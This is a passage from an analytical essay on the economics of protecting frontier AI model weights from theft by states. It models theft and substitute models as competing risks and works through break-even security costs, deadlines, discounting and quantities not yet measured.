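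This is the formula for a single risk with the rate r + s, so independent constant rates simply add. Commey uses the same rule to combine theft, distillation, purchases and foreign releases into one rate. The average wait is then:

average wait = 1/(r + s)

If theft happens after six months on average and a substitute appears after four, the combined rate is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 a month, and the average wait for whichever comes first is 12/5, or 2.4 months. The table shows what happens when security improves.

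| Average time to theft | Average wait if a substitute takes 4 months | Average wait if a substitute takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 4.0 months |
| 12 months | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 39 months | 3.6 months | 9.2 months |
| Theft is impossible | 4.0 months | 12.0 months |

Increasing the time to theft from six months to twelve gains 0.6 months against an adversary with fast substitutes and two months against one with slow ones. Even perfect security gains only 1.6 months if a substitute takes four months.

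The formula also shows how quickly the returns diminish. The chance that theft is the route by which the adversary gets the capability is r/(r + s). Adding one month to the average time to theft adds the square of that chance to the average wait:

gain per extra month = [r/(r + s)]²

If a substitute takes four months to arrive on average and theft takes six, theft comes first 40 per cent of the time, and adding a month to the average time to theft gives 0.16 months of real delay. If theft takes 12 months on average, it comes first only 25 per cent of the time, and another month adds 0.06 months. If the substitute takes 12 months instead of four, the extra month adds 0.44 months when theft takes six months and 0.25 months when it takes 12.

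The same reasoning applies to delaying a substitute. If theft takes six months and a substitute takes four, delaying the substitute by a month adds 0.36 months, more than twice as much as delaying theft by a month. A developer in that position may gain more from stopping distillation than from guarding its weights better.

### Adding a deadline

Some harms are possible only until defenders have finished a particular job, such as replacing a weak encryption method. The chance that the adversary gets the capability before that date is:

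chance of access in time = 1 − e^(−(r + s)D)

With a deadline of six months, the results are:

| Average time to theft | Chance of access in time if a substitute takes 4 months | Chance of access in time if a substitute takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 92% | 78% |
| 12 months | 86% | 63% |

Suppose an adversary who gets access in time would cause a single loss of $10 billion. Doubling the time to theft would then be worth about $530 million if substitutes for the model arrive quickly and about $1.4 billion if they arrive slowly.

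A later deadline makes the delay less valuable here. If defenders need 12 months, the adversary will almost certainly have the capability by then, and doubling the time to theft lowers the chance of that by only one percentage point with fast substitutes and nine with slow ones.

The opposite is true of harm that continues every month. A longer deadline then leaves more months in which delay can prevent damage. The average number of months before the deadline in which the adversary lacks the capability is:

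protected months = (1 − e^(−(r + s)D))/(r + s)

With a six-month deadline, doubling the time to theft adds 0.39 protected months against fast substitutes and 0.69 against slow ones. Without a deadline, it adds 0.6 months against fast substitutes and two against slow ones. Anyone using the calculation therefore has to decide whether the harm occurs as a single event or accumulates over time.

The date on which defences are ready is also hard to define. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, points out that a repair protects only the users who install it and that many install repairs slowly, although the study does not observe installation itself. For most software, D should therefore be the date when most users have installed the repair, which may be long after the repair was made. If that date is unpredictable, Commey's window formula is better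 because it treats the defenders' progress as random too.

### The break-even cost

Extra security is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it prevents. For harm that continues every month, the break-even cost is:

C = h × protected months gained

If the adversary would do $1 billion of damage a month and no deadline applies, doubling the time until the theft is worth up to $600 million when substitutes for the model arrive quickly and $2 billion when they arrive slowly.

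One downside of delaying theft through strict security is slower research. The forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes how researchers would wait for approval before running experiments, lose access to some tools and results, and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. According to the post, safety research would suffer more than other work because much of it requires wide access to the newest models. The post gives no figure for the slowdown.

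A developer can still calculate how large a slowdown would be acceptable if a month of lost research is as bad for its country as a month in which the adversary has the capability. If the extra security costs no money and protects one important model a year, it breaks even when it slows research by 5 per cent against fast substitutes or 17 per cent against slow ones. A 10 per cent slowdown would lose 1.2 months of research a year, which is too much against fast substitutes but acceptable against slow ones. If the same measures protected two models a year and each theft would do separate harm, both limits would double.

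In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage calls it reasonable to think that protecting AI against states would slow research too much to be worth the effort. Brundage disagrees, however, and thinks the weights are worth protecting. The calculation supports either view, depending on how soon a substitute would arrive.

Full-scale data centres at RAND's highest security level would cost far more, tens of billions of dollars by Nevo's estimate in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Suppose one costs $20 billion and raises the average time to theft from six months to the 39 implied by Dean's definition. To justify that cost for a single model, the monthly harm would have to exceed $16 billion against fast substitutes, or $3.9 billion against slow ones. If the data centre protected ten such models over its life, these figures would fall to $1.6 billion and $390 million. It would also protect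 against sabotage, so delaying theft need not justify the whole cost.

Such sums may be worth spending for a country but not for a company. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the possible harm, and that a company that invests heavily on its own falls behind its competitors. If a company bears a tenth of a monthly loss of $1 billion, doubling the time to theft when substitutes are slow is worth $2 billion to the country but only $200 million to the company. The company would then refuse to spend $1 billion on security, even though the spending would be worthwhile for the country.

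A company may even be right, from its own point of view, to spend nothing extra on security. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of firms that use AI, the best amount of AI-specific security is zero until the first dollar spent prevents at least a dollar of expected losses. Above that point, the best amount rises more slowly than the potential loss. For each unit of AI it uses, a firm should spend one unit on security when the first unit would prevent four units of losses, and two when it would prevent nine. The same threshold applies to any security whose benefit can be expressed in money, although the model is not about stolen weights.

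### Which input matters most

To compare the inputs, suppose that theft takes six months on average, extra security raises this to 12 months, a substitute takes six months, defences are ready after 12 months and the harm is $1 billion a month. The break-even cost is then $860 million. The table shows how the break-even cost changes when one input is halved or doubled.

| Input | Break-even cost if halved | Break-even cost if doubled |
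|---|---|---|
| Monthly harm ($1 billion) | $430 million | $1,710 million |
| Average time to a substitute (6 months) | $390 million | $1,390 million |
| Time that security adds before theft (6 months) | $530 million | $1,240 million |
| Time until defences are ready (12 months) | $510 million | $990 million |
| Average time to theft at the start (6 months, which security doubles) | $950 million | $610 million |

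The monthly harm has the largest effect, and it matters even more in practice than in the table. Estimates of the time to a substitute differ by a factor of two or three, but nobody knows whether a stolen model would do millions or many billions of dollars of damage a month.

The time to a substitute is the next most important input. It also affects whether further security is worth buying, because it determines how quickly the returns diminish. The starting time to theft matters less, which helps because developers find it very hard to estimate. An error of a factor of two in either direction changes the break-even cost by less than a third.

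### Where the calculation fails

Theft and substitution may not be independent, and a shared cause can make the simple formula far too optimistic or far too pessimistic. Suppose both depend mainly on how many skilled people the state assigns to AI, so that the two times always stay in the same proportion. If theft takes six months on average and a substitute takes four, the substitute always comes first, and doubling the time to theft does not postpone access. If the substitute takes 12 months, theft always comes first, and doubling the time to theft postpones access by six months on average, three times as much as when the two are independent.

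A state that finds the weights harder to steal may also put more effort into distillation. Suppose the time to theft doubles, and the state responds by cutting its time to a substitute from 12 months to eight. The average wait then rises from four months to 4.8 instead of six, so more than half of the benefit is lost.

An attacker's reaction can also help the defender. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who decides how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, and an attacker who then decides whether an attack is still worthwhile. The paper calculates the outcome for 25,921 combinations of the cost of finding flaws and the cost of repairing them. If both costs are high, the defender does best to spend nothing extra. If either is low enough, the defender does best to spend until the attacker gives up. Between these extremes, the defender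 spends money and the attacker still attacks, succeeding a third of the time in one example.

If security persuades a thief to give up, the rate of theft falls to zero, and the gain from the same spending could be much larger than the simple formula predicts. A criminal group that wants a profit is more likely to give up than a state that has made the theft a top priority.

Substitutes also improve. In a separate report on AI research methods, RAND found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The chance of getting a substitute in a given month should therefore rise over time instead of staying constant. At the opposite extreme from a constant chance, the substitute arrives on a fixed date. Doubling the time to theft would then gain 0.5 months if that date is four months away and 2.4 months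 if it is 12 months away, compared with 0.6 and two months if the chance is constant. A steadily rising chance lies between these extremes, so how the chance changes over time matters much less than the average time to a substitute.

More importantly, substitutes can improve while the developer is still building its defences. If the average time to a substitute falls from 12 months to six before the new security is ready, doubling the time to theft gains one month instead of two. The calculation should therefore use the time to a substitute expected when the security starts to work.

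Finally, a theft may go unnoticed, so the lack of any confirmed public case puts only a weak limit on the rate. Suppose three developers have each gone two years without a known theft, which makes 72 months in total. If every theft became known, a constant rate above about 4 per cent a month would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing this record, so the average time to theft would be unlikely to be below 24 months. But if only one theft in ten became known, the same record would be compatible with an average as short as 2.4 months.

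Dean's scenario assumes that the US government discovers China's theft of a leading model within a month. If discovery takes years, the developer may keep paying to protect a model that China already has, and defenders may prepare too slowly because they don't know it has been stolen.

### When later harm should count for less

Economists often discount later costs and benefits, giving them less weight than immediate ones. Commey uses a rate of 0.35 a year, so harm a year from now counts for 30 per cent less than harm today. Gan uses 0.25 per cent a month, so harm a year from now counts for only 3 per cent less.

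For harm that continues every month, discounting has the same effect as adding another rate to r and s. If ρ (rho) is the monthly discount rate and there is no deadline, the break-even cost of raising security is:

C = h × [1/(r₂ + s + ρ) − 1/(r₁ + s + ρ)]

Here r₁ is the rate of theft before the improvement and r₂ is the rate after it. The choice of discount rate has a modest effect. With slow substitutes, doubling the time to theft is worth two months of harm without discounting, 1.95 months at Gan's rate and 1.5 months at Commey's.

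The discount rate matters far more for a single catastrophe that would follow whenever the adversary got the capability. Without discounting or a deadline, delaying such a catastrophe has no value, because it still happens, only later. With slow substitutes, doubling the time to theft is worth 0.5 per cent of the loss at Gan's rate and 4.4 per cent, about nine times as much, at Commey's.

Discounting is easiest to defend for money, since a government that spends $1 billion next year instead of today can earn interest on it in the meantime. It is also defensible if each month of delay brings some chance of avoiding the harm altogether, because the adversary's government might change or someone might make the capability harmless. A rate of 0.35 a year would suit a danger that lasts just under three years on average. But an analyst who has already included a deadline for the same reason should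 not discount for it again.

Discounting deaths simply because they happen later is much harder to justify. A person killed in 2028 loses no less than one killed in 2027. For deaths, the calculation should explicitly state the chance that the danger will have passed by the later date, rather than including it in a discount rate.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that are needed for a decision about releasing a model but that nobody has measured. They make up the first six rows of the table, and the other four rows are specific to theft. Commey also recommends that developers record from the start who receives a model, how soon protections are in use and how often safeguards block defenders. Most of the methods in the table depend on records like these.

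| Unmeasured quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Time for a capable adversary to get an adequate substitute by any route | Test every new open or foreign model on the specific dangerous task, and combine the dates with intelligence on theft and distillation |
| Time and cost for ordinary defenders to get a model they can legally use | Survey hospitals, small companies and software maintainers after each major release |
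| Time from getting a model to having a working protection in use | Record when defenders get access, finish each repair and see users install it |
| Number of attackers who can act only because a model is public, and the harm they do | Compare attacks before and after open releases, and examine which models the attackers used |
| Extra protection from giving more defenders access, and the relative cost of attack and defence | Give access to randomly chosen groups at different times, and price comparable attacks and repairs |
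| How often safeguards block legitimate defenders, how long an exception takes, and whether secret data stays in-house | Replay real incident records through commercial models, and log refusals and exceptions |
| Rate of theft | Hire skilled teams to attempt realistic thefts and record how long they take |
| Share of thefts that go unnoticed | Let the same teams copy harmless dummy weights without warning the security staff |
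| Research lost to extra security | Introduce strict rules in some teams earlier than in others and compare their output |
| Monthly harm from an adversary's access | Collect expert estimates for specific attacks and check them against the cost of past ones |

The rate of theft may be one of the easier quantities to measure. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command carry out realistic attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. If such teams succeeded in half of their three-month attempts, the rate, assuming it is constant, would be 23 per cent a month, and the average time to theft just over four months. A year of exercises at one company would provide only four attempts, so the estimate would be very uncertain at first. It might also be too low, because a rival state can spend years preparing, or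 too high, because the teams might receive passwords that a real attacker would have to steal.

The monthly harm affects the result most and is the hardest input to measure, since no state is known to have used a stolen frontier model. A developer can instead start with the cost of a security improvement and calculate how much monthly harm would justify it. If an improvement costs $100 million and gains 0.6 months of delay, the developer only has to judge whether the adversary's access would do more than about $170 million of harm a month.
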